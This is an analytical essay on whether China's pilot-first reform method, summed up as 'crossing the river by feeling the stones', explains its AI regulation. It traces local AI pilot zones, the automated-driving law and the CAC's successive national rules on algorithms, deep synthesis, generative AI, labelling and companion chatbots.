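# "Crossing the river by feeling the stones" as a model for Chinese AI regulation

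## The phrase and the policy method behind it, from the reform era to Xi Jinping

"Crossing the river by feeling the stones" (摸着石头过河, *mōzhe shítou guò hé*) is a Chinese folk saying that Communist Party leaders took up as a motto for economic reform. It describes wading across a river that has no bridge, testing each stone before putting weight on it. As a policy method, it means trying a measure on a small scale and looking at the results before deciding whether to adopt it nationwide. Chinese officials call an approved trial of this kind a pilot (试点, *shìdiǎn*).

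Applied to artificial intelligence, the phrase offers an explanation of why China, as of December 2026, has many rules on AI but no comprehensive national AI law. On this account, the government is deliberately putting off a general law until it knows enough to write a good one. In the meantime, it lets some cities run trials and writes narrow national rules for one use of AI at a time. Anyone can check the rules to see what regulators did, but there is less evidence about why they did it and whether they learned anything along the way.

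The phrase is shorthand for a comparison with the reform era, and specialists on Chinese AI rules tend to use other terms. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan (2023) calls the rules vertical, because each covers one use of the technology, and iterative, because regulators supplement or replace a rule that proves insufficient. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) describes fast, targeted responses to concrete problems in place of one overarching law. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the river comparison, with case studies of autonomous driving and financial AI that follow local experiments as they turn into national standards.

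Regulators can appear cautious either by expanding a local trial into a national standard or by issuing a national rule and revising it later. A local trial exposes only a few places to a mistake and leaves the others for comparison. Because a national rule binds every company it covers from the first day, regulators have no unaffected province to compare when they assess its effects. How well the river phrase fits AI depends mostly on which procedure Chinese regulators have used.

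### Chen Yun's stones

Chen Yun, for decades the Party's leading economic planner, used the saying when discussing prices at a cabinet meeting on 7 April 1950. He said that rising prices were bad and that falling prices hurt production too, so the government should feel for the stones and keep steady.

The phrase became a reform slogan thirty years later, through Chen's speech to a Party conference on 16 December 1980. The official English text is in *Selected Works of Chen Yun Volume III* (1999). Chen told the delegates that reform was necessary but complicated, that it should start in selected areas, and that leaders should keep evaluating the experience. The translation omits the stones and has Chen conclude that "we should 'cross the river cautiously.'" Shenzhen Noted's *reforming rhetoric 1*, a blog post on the language of the period, gives the original Chinese, which does mention the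 stones. The post also explains that the saying is a two-part expression, in which the speaker gives the first half and the listener supplies the second. The usual second half here is about keeping steady. "Cautiously" is therefore a fair rendering of what Chen's audience would have heard, and the emphasis was more on not falling in than on discovery.

The rest of the speech argues for tighter central control, although later readers associate the phrase with a free-for-all. Chen wanted to freeze the prices of state and collective enterprises' products for at least half a year, freeze local governments' unspent money, and have them lend their surplus to the centre. He complained that small factories were taking business from large ones and that localities were building plants that duplicated existing ones. Without centralism, he warned, there would be chaos and reform would fail. The speech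 therefore complicates any contrast between a loose reform era and a controlling present.

Deng Xiaoping, by then the most powerful figure in the Party, spoke at the same conference on 25 December. In *Implement the Policy of Readjustment, Ensure Stability and Unity* (Deng, 1980), he began by endorsing Chen's speech in full and predicted that it would guide economic work for a long time. Deng went on to lead the reforms, and the saying has been associated with him ever since, though Chen popularized it.

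### From a local trial to a national law

Chinese legal instruments rank by who issues them. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by the regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet. Below these are the departmental rules of ministries and agencies, and the local regulations that provincial and city congresses pass for their own territory. Neither of these two has a fixed rank over the other, and central bodies settle conflicts between them.

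The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann argued that China's economic reformers often implemented policies in a few places first and passed the statute last, rather than following the textbook order of study, statute, and implementation. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), he called this pattern "experimentation under hierarchy", in which localities try policies and the central leadership decides which ones spread.

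The process starts with a local problem that existing national policy does not solve. Local officials try a remedy, with or without approval. Those who act without approval can present the trial as a search for ways to meet priorities in a leader's speech or a development plan. But Heilmann (2009) stresses in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* that a trial does not get far unless somebody senior takes it up. Patrons higher in the Party can protect local innovators or stop them, and central leaders choose which results other places should copy. The chosen policy then spreads "from point to surface" (由点到面), from a few places to the whole country, a practice that Heilmann traces to the Communists' years as revolutionaries. A national regulation or law may follow, often long afterwards.

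Local officials had reason to take the risk because backing from Beijing made failure less damaging, and a success that became a national model helped their careers. Heilmann therefore thought it nearly meaningless to ask whether a given experiment came from the bottom or the top, as most came partly from each.

Experiments took three forms. Experimental regulations are provisional rules that a government body issues for trial and expects to revise. Experimental points are places or organisations, such as a county or a group of factories, that test one policy. Experimental zones are territories whose governments have wide discretion over many policies. The best known is the Shenzhen special economic zone, set up in 1980.

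Heilmann's list includes experimental regulations, so a national rule with "interim" in its title belongs on it even if no city tried the rule beforehand. There is therefore a respectable precedent for calling China's national AI rules experiments. But because these rules apply nationwide, nobody can compare places that have the policy with places that do not, which is what made the method informative.

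Bankruptcy law took more than twenty years to go through the whole sequence. At the start of the 1980s China had no bankruptcy procedure for state-owned factories. Debts mounted, and in 1983 officials began work on a national regulation, according to the Tokyo Foundation's *Made in China 2025 and the Role of Policy Experimentation* (2023), which draws on Heilmann's research. The government of Shenyang, an industrial city in the northeast, issued trial rules for collectively owned enterprises in 1985. On 3 August 1986 it declared a local maker of explosion-proof equipment bankrupt, the first such case in the People's Republic. On 2 December the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed an Enterprise Bankruptcy Law "for trial implementation", which covered state-owned enterprises nationwide and took effect in 1988.

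Few enterprises went through bankruptcy at first. A state firm provided its workers with housing, pensions and medical care, and closing the firm meant finding someone else to pay for them. In 1994 the State Council began a new round of pilots in 18 cities, where the proceeds from a bankrupt firm's land went first to resettling its workers. By 1997 the programme had reached 111 cities. The Asian financial crisis then made state-sector debt urgent, and full-scale reform of the enterprises began. The Standing Committee passed the permanent Enterprise Bankruptcy Law on 27 August 2006. It took effect on 1 June 2007, so some accounts date it to 2007.

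This history includes both procedures that matter for AI. One is to try a policy in a few places, as in Shenyang and the 18 cities. The other is to issue a national rule provisionally, as with the 1986 law, which was marked as provisional in its title and which the legislature replaced twenty years later.

It is less clear what the long delay proves. A sceptic could say that the leadership was deadlocked over state enterprises and that the pilots filled the time. Heilmann (2008) concedes much of this in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, a study of the state sector. Repeated trials up to the mid-1990s left the enterprises' political protection and financial privileges untouched, and were arguably wasteful by a narrow standard of economic efficiency. The broad reforms came only when the Asian crisis and the negotiations over joining the World Trade Organization forced them. Heilmann argues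 that the trials had by then changed what managers and officials thought possible, so that they had practices to draw on when the shock arrived. That seems plausible for bankruptcy, where several cities had already worked through the question of who pays the workers. It is also hard to test, and Heilmann admits elsewhere that nobody can observe policy learning as it happens; analysts infer it later from changes in the debate and in the policies.

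The same difficulty applies to any law that a government keeps postponing, including an AI law. One cannot tell from the delay alone whether officials are learning or unable to agree.

The metaphor is also imperfect because a person crossing a river knows where the other bank is. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, Heilmann criticises economists who describe Chinese reform as a set of coordinated steps toward a known end. Leaders could not agree on what a reformed state sector should look like, and they were unsure which instruments would work. By the mid-1980s they understood that a coordinated package would be the best way to reform the enterprises, but their modest attempts at one stalled early, which left them with piecemeal trials.

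### What the trials got wrong

In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, Heilmann found that large-scale trials promoted learning and growth in sectors where political elites could benefit from supporting private and international business, but largely failed to deliver social goods. Social goods needed both active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government, and local ingenuity could not make up for the lack of them. Rural health care is a partial exception. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang, whose work Heilmann discusses, found that local practice had a real influence on national health policy, although local initiatives there also failed without support from above.

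AI policy includes both kinds of policy. When a city lets companies test driverless taxis, firms and officials gain if the test goes well. Protecting people from discriminatory pricing algorithms has no comparable backers, and Heilmann's evidence suggests that local trials work poorly for this kind of task.

In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang used government documents to build a dataset of more than 600 policy experiments from 1980 onward. To learn how a policy would work nationally, ministries needed trial sites that resembled China as a whole, but in more than 80% of the experiments the sites were better off economically than the rest of the country. Wang and Yang attribute much of this bias to differing incentives across levels of government. The centre may want to learn whether a policy works, while an official whose promotion depends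 on the trial wants it to succeed.

Wang and Yang also found that local politicians put extra resources into making an experiment succeed, an effort that nobody could repeat once the policy went to the whole country. Suppose a trial raises farm incomes by 10% in a prosperous county whose leaders spent twice their normal budget on it. A ministry that attributes the full 10% to the policy will expect too much from it in a poor county that gets no extra money.

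According to *Policy Experimentation in China*, the central government only partly corrects for this, and the error carries over into the national policies that come out of the trials. The country can therefore adopt a policy because its pilot succeeded, even when the success had little to do with the policy. This is a more serious objection than that some pilots fail, since officials can still learn from a failed pilot. Wang and Yang do not conclude that China should have done without experiments, and they credit Chinese institutions with making trials on such a scale possible. But their finding weakens any argument that China knows a policy works because it piloted it, and it is a reason to look closely at where ministries have placed AI pilot zones since 2019.

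### Experimentation under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping became Party leader in November 2012. His period is associated with top-level design (顶层设计), the planning of reform by the central leadership, but the river phrase remained in use. When the Party's Central Committee adopted a reform programme in November 2013, it promised to combine top-level design with feeling for the stones.

In practice, control shifted toward the central government. In the bankruptcy trials, it had set the goals and left localities to find the means. Under top-level design, the Tokyo Foundation article says, it takes the larger role in both setting goals and choosing means, and many pilots came under a leading group headed by Xi. Xi has also insisted that every reform have a basis in law and that local governments carry out State Council decisions without "creative practices" of their own.

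The demand for a legal basis changed how a trial begins. Since 2015 China's Legislation Law has allowed the national legislature to suspend parts of a law in chosen places for a fixed period, so that a pilot there does not break it. In the 1980s a mayor could start a trial first and look for a patron afterwards, but a mayor whose idea conflicts with a statute now needs permission in advance. Liu and Huang (2025), in *Institutionalized trial and error*, see a wider turn toward rule-based experimentation in the history of rural reform zones.

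How much experimentation survived all this is in dispute. One measure, which the Tokyo Foundation article takes from Heilmann, is the share of central government documents on economic reform whose titles refer to experiments. The article puts the share at around 30% for the first two decades of reform. The share fell to about 13% after 1997, rose back above 20% in 2003 under Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, and has stayed at or below 10% since 2015. Xi cannot account for the whole decline, because the steepest fall came fifteen years before he took office, when ministries were reorganising and China was adjusting to international trade rules.

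Official documents on Made in China 2025, the industrial plan announced under Xi in 2015, give a different impression. The Tokyo Foundation article reports that the word "pilot" appears in 51.8% of national documents on the plan, 56.6% of provincial ones and 73.8% of those from cities. These figures contradict the decline less than they seem to, because a document whose title announces an experiment is probably about one, whereas a document that only mentions pilots in its text may be repeating standard wording. Still, the word is most common at the city level, the lowest of the three, where officials would have to run the pilots.

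*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, a 2023 article in the *China Quarterly*, argues that local officials still experiment because their superiors now order them to. Trying something new remains risky, but ignoring a direct command to innovate may be riskier. The article disputes a common explanation for the decline in experimentation, that Xi's anti-corruption campaign frightened local officials out of trying anything new. It draws on more than 3,000 local regulations and on fieldwork about attracting foreign investment in Foshan, on the southern coast, and Ganzhou, which is inland.

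The two positions can be reconciled if there are now fewer trials that begin with a local problem and more that begin with an instruction. In that case, policymakers probably learn less from the trials, because an official who has to produce an innovation by the end of the year will be tempted to pick one that looks good and offends nobody. That would worsen the bias that Wang and Yang found, though nobody seems to have measured this.

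Experiments are also more likely to survive in investment policy. Heilmann found that trials did well where cities compete, as they do for foreign factories, and where local officials gain directly from a scheme that works. Local trials are harder in the control of online content and algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads the drafting of most rules in that field, and a single city has little room to try its own rules for a service that people use all over the country.

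## Local AI pilots since 2019

Since 2019 two Chinese ministries have approved AI pilot zones under almost the same name. The Ministry of Science and Technology has "innovation and development" zones, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has "innovation and application" zones. A city can hold both titles, as Shanghai does. Even China Daily, a state newspaper, mixes them up in *National AI innovation pilot area launched in Jinan* (2019), which gives an MIIT zone the "innovation development" label.

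Both programmes mainly promote industry. Regulatory experiments are easier to find in the AI regulations that Shenzhen and Shanghai passed in 2022. They are easiest to find in automated driving, where local trials preceded a draft national statute.

### Two sets of zones

The Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) began the pilot zones with Beijing, supporting the city's application in a letter of 20 February. In August, the ministry's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) set general rules and a target of about 20 zones by 2023, mostly cities. The ministry created seven zones in 2019 and announced four more in March 2020, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

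Cities apply for pilot status, and the conditions favour places that already have an AI industry. An applicant needs research institutes, a special fund for AI and, in principle, a national high-tech zone. Its core AI industry should exceed 5 billion yuan (about $700 million at the time), and related industries 20 billion yuan.

Zones demonstrate AI in fields from farming to elder care. They may also try out policies on matters such as data protection, intellectual property and tax, and run long-term "social experiments" that record how AI changes behaviour, jobs and incomes. Each zone then proposes measures that could be used elsewhere, and the ministry refines them into a national example. On paper this is Heilmann's step from point to surface, but the guidelines exempt no zone from any national rule, so they let a city try little that it could not have tried already. In its revised *Guidelines*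 (2020), the ministry shifted the zones' focus further toward solving problems in AI research and commercialisation.

MIIT's programme is more openly industrial. Shanghai received the first zone, and on 14 October 2019 the ministry approved the second, shared by Jinan and Qingdao. China Daily reported that the two cities would use their manufacturing and big data resources to promote AI applications. The purpose had changed little by January 2026, when eight government departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing. Webull's *Eight departments*, an English version of the plan on an investors' news feed, lists the zones under promoting applications in key regions. Later that year, MIIT gave its zones a clearer regulatory task by using them to try out ethics review.

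### What Shenzhen and Shanghai allow

City legislatures can do more than zone administrators. As a special economic zone, Shenzhen can pass regulations that depart from national law, within limits. In October 2020 the central leadership told the city to take the lead in exploring AI, self-driving vehicles and several other fields. When the city's congress considered a draft AI regulation in 2021, it said the regulation would serve as a pilot for national AI legislation, in a statement quoted by Iris Deng of the *South China Morning Post*.

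The final text, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), took effect on 1 November 2022. Most of its 73 articles concern research, funding, data and talent. Article 44 matters most to firms that want to try something new. It lets a company pilot a low-risk AI system, such as one for sorting parcels, when neither China nor Shenzhen has a standard for it, provided the system meets an advanced international standard. Elsewhere the missing standard might delay the product.

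The permission in Article 44 is narrow because it excludes areas that involve national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety, where a firm would most want a clear right to experiment. Tech Wire Asia (2022) reported that the legislators dropped the draft's fast-track review for testing medical AI products and settled for encouraging local hospitals to use AI.

Shanghai's regulation, in force since 1 October 2022, relies more on tolerance. Article 65 of *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022), as translated in the AGORA database, says city departments may draw up a list of minor violations that they will handle through criticism or a talk with the company instead of punishment. The article also provides for exploring sandboxes, in which regulators let firms try products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Article 9 encourages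 any AI innovation that laws and regulations do not explicitly prohibit.

The benefit to firms depends on later documents. Both city governments still had to write the measures for regulating AI by risk level, and Shanghai's departments were not required to produce the list of minor violations.

Still, unlike the national rules, both regulations cover AI as a whole. Both provide for advance checks on high-risk AI, and for disclosure and later supervision of the rest. They could therefore serve as trials for a comprehensive AI law. Shanghai defers to the central government on online content. Its provision on deep synthesis (software that generates or alters images, sound or video) bans only conduct that the state already prohibits.

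### Automated driving

Shanghai issued rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads in February 2018, as the city's economic commission recounts in *《上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（征求意见稿）》起草说明*, a drafting note for a later revision. In April three ministries issued national test rules on a trial basis. More than 26 provinces and cities then wrote their own detailed rules, which differed. Hainan, Changsha and Cangzhou provided for tests on expressways. Guangzhou and Changsha allowed tests with nobody in the driver's seat. At least nine places went beyond testing and explored "demonstration application", in which automated vehicles carry passengers or goods.

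In June 2019 the ministries asked local governments to report on their tests, and in November they began to revise the national rules, partly to meet the demand for demonstration application. The title of the revised 2021 rules includes both "road testing" and "demonstration application". This account comes from MIIT's drafting note for the revision, *《智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）》（征求意见稿）编制说明*. MIIT has an interest in showing that it listened, but the note is specific about what the localities tried and when the ministries asked them about it, and the change in the rules is consistent with its account.

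Cities also copied from one another. Shenzhen's transport bureau says in *《深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）》的编制说明* that it began studying the policies of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in October 2024 and borrowed from them for its own test rules. Beijing drafted a regulation to write what it had learned from a demonstration zone dating from 2020 into city law. According to the city's explanatory note, *关于《北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）》的说明*, the zone had licensed 31 companies, with more than 28 million kilometres of test driving.

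Shenzhen was ahead on the legal status of automated cars. Its regulation on connected vehicles, in force since 1 August 2022, allowed them to be registered and used on the city's roads. It also made the driver responsible for traffic violations, or the owner or manager when a fully automated car has no driver.

On 17 November 2023, four central ministries set up their own trial, inviting carmakers and the companies that would operate the vehicles to apply jointly to put Level 3 and Level 4 cars on public roads in limited areas. Under set conditions, both kinds of car drive themselves, though a Level 3 car may need a person to take over and a Level 4 car does not. Both still had to have a safety officer in the driver's seat, as Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain for the law firm Han Kun in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*. One stated aim in MIIT's consultation draft, *关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知（征求意见稿）*,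 was to gather experience to help revise laws and standards. The industry commentator 小参 (2026), in *自动驾驶责任入法，试点城市要补哪些能力？*, counts nine groups of companies in the first selection, in 2024, whose vehicles were to run in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Chongqing, Zhengzhou and Danzhou.

By August 2026, legislators could draw on experience from extensive test driving. China Daily's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports MIIT totals of more than 57,000 kilometres of roads open for testing and demonstration and more than 220 million kilometres of test driving. When MIIT wrote its drafting note for the 2021 rules, the figures were about 2,000 kilometres of road and 2 million kilometres of test driving.

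On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress took up a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Chapter 6 covers automated driving (Articles 95 to 103 in Newly Possible's unofficial translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*). An automated car must pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before its maker or importer can obtain a licence for it. Once registered, the car may drive itself under the conditions it was designed for. If it commits a violation while driving itself, the maker or importer is responsible, and must prove any claim that the automated function was not involved. The chapter also requires compulsory insurance and gives the police access to vehicle data after a crash. 小参 points out that it does not settle who pays compensation in every crash.

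The chapter continues the pilots in part. Article 95 commits the state to supporting road testing and demonstration application, the two activities in the title of the 2021 rules. In *热点回应丨自动驾驶写入法律意味着什么*, Cui (2026) interviewed the law professor Wu Shenkuo for *Science and Technology Daily*. In Wu's view, the chapter provides a single legal basis for what pilots, administrative rules and technical standards had governed until then. An executive at a self-driving company told Cui that the chapter should gradually reduce the differences between local rules.

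Unlike Shenzhen's rule, however, the draft holds the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations, rather than the driver or owner. The trials may have shown that Shenzhen's rule worked badly, or the drafters may have preferred a different one. The official rationale does not settle which. Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) lists four guiding ideas, none of which mentions pilots: balancing safety with industrial development, tackling prominent problems, convenience for the public, and consistency with other laws.

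The dates also fit the model awkwardly. According to the Shanghai drafting note, the Ministry of Public Security published a draft revision of the traffic law in March 2021 that already covered driverless cars and number plates for connected vehicles. This was after the early road tests, but over a year before Shenzhen's regulation took effect and more than two years before the national trial, so the intention to legislate came before both. The later trials may still have shaped the text, and comparing the 2021 and 2026 drafts would at least show what changed. The cycle is also incomplete, since the August session was only the draft's first reading.

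### Ethics review: the rule first, then the pilot

For AI ethics, the national rules came before the pilot, reversing the classic order. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other bodies adopted nationwide trial measures in March 2026 and released them in April, and the pilot followed to work out how to apply them. According to CSET's introduction to the draft version, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the main duty is for companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or use an outside one. The committee checks that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order under the Communist Party.

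MIIT scheduled its AI ethics review pilot for 1 June to 30 November 2026, in the provinces that have its AI zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. Each province was to nominate one or two cities. MIIT would track the cities' reviews and expert assessments monthly, help them share risk information, and resolve practical problems. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists standards, databases of risk cases and technical tools among the expected products. The cities' summary reports are due after the pilot ends, so December 2026 is too early for a final evaluation.

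Officials can use a pilot of this kind to learn useful things, such as who should sit on a committee and what a review costs a small firm. It is less suited to finding out whether China should require ethics reviews at all, because the ministries had adopted the requirement before the pilot began. Cities also have good reason to describe their reviews as a success, since regions that perform well receive public recognition and preferential policies and funding, according to SESEC. Six months is a short time to learn anything about emotional dependence.

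### Lessons from strong cities

The science ministry's 5-billion-yuan condition openly favors better-off places, a bias Wang and Yang found in earlier trials. The guidelines ask for some balance between regions and admit counties, but a county also has to show obvious advantages in AI. EHangzhou's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020) reports that Deqing, in Zhejiang province, became the first county zone in 2019. The ethics pilot relied on MIIT's earlier selection of industrial zones, and the national driving trial included Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

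A trial in a rich city can help officials find technical faults that are likely to occur elsewhere too. A car that fails to notice pedestrians in Shanghai, for example, will probably fail to notice them in a poor inland city. The trial is much less useful for learning whether the inland city's police could reconstruct what the software did in the seconds before a crash, since that takes staff and equipment that Shanghai is more likely to have. It is also much less useful for learning how ethics committees would work in cities with few AI specialists to sit on them.

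The revision of the road-test rules remains the best-documented case of local practice being written into a national AI rule, but the evidence comes from a ministry that helped write the rule, not from an independent evaluation. The zone guidelines and Shenzhen's official commentary on its AI regulation describe how local experience is supposed to help the rest of the country, but they date from the start of the trials and so cannot show whether it did. The science ministry told every zone to report to it each December and promised to assess the results. If the zones complied, the ministry should now have several years of reports that could be used to find out.

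## National rules for one use of AI at a time, 2021 to 2026

Local trials played little part in the rules for online AI services. Between 2021 and 2026 central regulators issued five sets of nationwide rules, each covering one use of AI. The CAC, the internet regulator, published every draft and issued the final texts with other agencies.

| Subject | Draft | Adopted or issued | In force | Problem behind it |
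|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | News feeds outside the Party's control; treatment of delivery workers |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Face-swap videos and other deepfakes |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Chatbots after ChatGPT |
| Labelling of AI content | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Synthetic content that people take for real |
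| Human-like interaction | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | Emotional dependence on chatbots; self-harm |

### The algorithm registry

The first rules began with the Party's alarm at Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that used algorithms to decide what each reader saw. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes how other grievances were added to the issue as it moved through the bureaucracy. One came from a 2020 magazine article about food delivery workers, whose apps set dangerous routes and delivery times. The article, which drew on research by labour sociologists, caused a public outcry, and within about a year the CAC had written protections for these workers into its rules.

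The final text, which never uses the term "artificial intelligence", reflects both origins. Platforms must manually adjust their lists of trending topics to fit official priorities. Users can switch off recommendations, and companies may not use people's data to charge them unreasonably different prices. Companies that schedule workers by algorithm must protect those workers' pay and rest.

The rules also set up the algorithm registry, a government filing system for algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. A provider reports how it trains and uses the algorithm, names the datasets and does its own assessment of the security risks. The public can see a shortened version of the filing.

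Later rules reused the registry. The deep synthesis rules extended filing to companies that supply the technology behind a service, and the generative AI measures required chatbot providers to file in the same system. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide to the 2026 rules by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises providers to check whether their existing filings need updating.

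Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding that makes each new regulation easier to build. The registry has also taught officials about the technology. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail, and the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors. The process also meant paperwork for the companies, some of which made more than five filings for a single app.

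### Five days before ChatGPT

The deep synthesis rules were prompted by face-swap videos, which caught the public's attention and made regulators think about deepfakes. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a less alarming name than "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted it. The rules require a digital watermark in all generated or edited content, and a visible label where the content could mislead the public.

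The agencies signed the rules on 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules already covered most generative AI, including text, but the CAC judged them insufficient. According to Sheehan, the drafters had been thinking of deepfakes, and labels work less well for text from a language model. That seems right, since a chatbot's user already knows that a machine wrote the answer, and a label doesn't correct any errors in it. Chatbots were also becoming general-purpose tools, with a wider range of risks. Finally, the rules applied only to services provided over the internet, so they did not cover generative AI running offline.

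By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, according to Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The CAC's new draft followed on 11 April, three months after the deep synthesis rules took effect. That was too soon for regulators to have learned much from how those rules worked, and they were reacting instead to a new product.

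### From the April draft to the July text

The regulators learned from the response to the April draft and rewrote the draft heavily within three months. The law firm Han Kun marks the changes line by line in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023).

The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China. The July text dropped development from that provision and exempted companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank could therefore use a language model to summarise its own files without being subject to the measures. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary also from Han Kun, attributes the exemption to public comments. The drafters also narrowed the security assessment from all services offered to the public to those that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

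The April draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which may be impossible for a model trained on text from millions of websites. The final text, from July, requires them to take effective measures to improve the data in those respects. The draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, so a single false answer from a chatbot could have counted as a breach. Under the final text, providers must take measures to make output more accurate and reliable, and regulators have to judge whether a company made a proper effort. Angela Huyue Zhang describes this as a shift towards a negligence standard. The regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model so that it would not repeat an illegal output.

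The draft let regulators fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000) if no other law set a penalty and the provider had refused to correct a violation or committed a serious one. It also let them terminate the service. The final text drops the fine and termination but keeps warnings, correction orders and suspension. Providers can still face penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which limits the effect of the change.

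The July text is stricter in a few places. Providers must report illegal content to the authorities, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

It is harder to say who brought about the changes. Duan, Cai and Jin write that the final text took up many suggestions from industry and the public. In a New York Times article republished by The Star as *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a lawyer who has represented Alibaba said that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. Scholars also took part in the debate. Angela Huyue Zhang reads the July text as a compromise between the CAC and agencies that wanted faster growth. The list of issuing bodies supports this, since the CAC published the draft alone but issued the final text with six others, including the national planning commission and the science and industry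 ministries. None of these accounts traces any specific change to a company's comment.

### Labels and companions

The labelling measures of 2025 built on the duty to mark synthetic content, which providers had been doing under the deep synthesis rules since January 2023. A voluntary technical guide in August 2023 suggested how to do it, and the 2025 measures came with a mandatory national standard that took effect on the same day. Providers now add a notice that people can see or hear, and a label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. When platforms review an app, they must check whether it generates content and labels it fully (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

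Of the five sets of rules, this one comes closest to a trial. Companies could use the voluntary guide for two years before the binding standard took effect, which gave regulators a chance to see what was practical. But regulators phased the rules in over time instead of trying them out in different places, and the duty to label was settled from the start.

The rules on human-like interaction regulate the relationship between a chatbot and its user as well as content. The CAC's draft of December 2025 covered services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that this could include nearly every public chatbot. The final text covers only continuous emotional interaction and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and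 research. The draft also required separate consent before a company could train a model on a user's conversations, while the final text requires it only for sensitive personal information in them.

The final text is stricter for minors, however. The draft let them use emotional companionship services with a guardian's permission, but the final text bans virtual partners and family members for minors. It also brings back the fine that the CAC dropped in 2023, in the same amounts, and doubles the maximum when a violation harms someone's life or health. The rules seem to have had an immediate effect. Maynard reports in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba said they would remove the companion chatbots from three popular apps by the day the rules took effect.

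The 2026 measures replace none of the earlier rules. According to Latham & Watkins, those rules still require the provider of a companion chatbot to file its algorithm, label its content, verify users' identities and meet the 2023 requirements on training data. The CAC published draft measures on digital virtual humans in April 2026, and in May it and the planning and industry regulators issued guidelines on AI agents. Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) links the guidelines to a goal of 70% adoption of smart terminals and AI agents by 2027.

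### Learning without a comparison

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, describes the series as problem-driven, application-oriented and iterative. In this account, regulators respond to observable risks instead of hypothetical ones, focus on how people use the technology, and build each rule on earlier ones. Zhang is also a participant in the debate and wrote an officially sanctioned commentary on the labelling measures.

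The term "problem-driven" only partly fits the companion rules. Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. As of February 2026, Singer and Sheehan knew of no comparably publicised case in China. The regulators were therefore acting partly on harm they had seen abroad, which suggests more foresight than Zhang Linghan's account credits them with.

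Sheehan gives a similar account of vertical and iterative regulation but pays more attention to its drawbacks. Companies have to work out how each new rule fits with the old ones, and Sheehan found that regulators accept this confusion so that they can keep up with a fast-changing technology. The difficulty for companies has probably grown since 2023. The chatbot developer Zhipu AI, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations.

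Both accounts fit the five sets of rules well, but neither shows that the rules were local trials like those of the reform era. Under these rules, regulators learn from comments on drafts, registry filings and problems that appear once a rule is in force. They probably learn more about costs to companies than about benefits to users. A company that cannot meet a retraining deadline will tell the CAC before the rule is final, but someone who pays more for a hotel room because an algorithm has profiled them may never find out.

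The CAC's ban on unreasonable price discrimination took effect for every platform in every province on 1 March 2022, so officials could only judge whether it had worked by comparing prices before and after. But the government's wider crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 could explain a fall in discriminatory pricing just as well. If the ban had covered hotels a year before flights, officials could have compared pricing in the two markets during that year.

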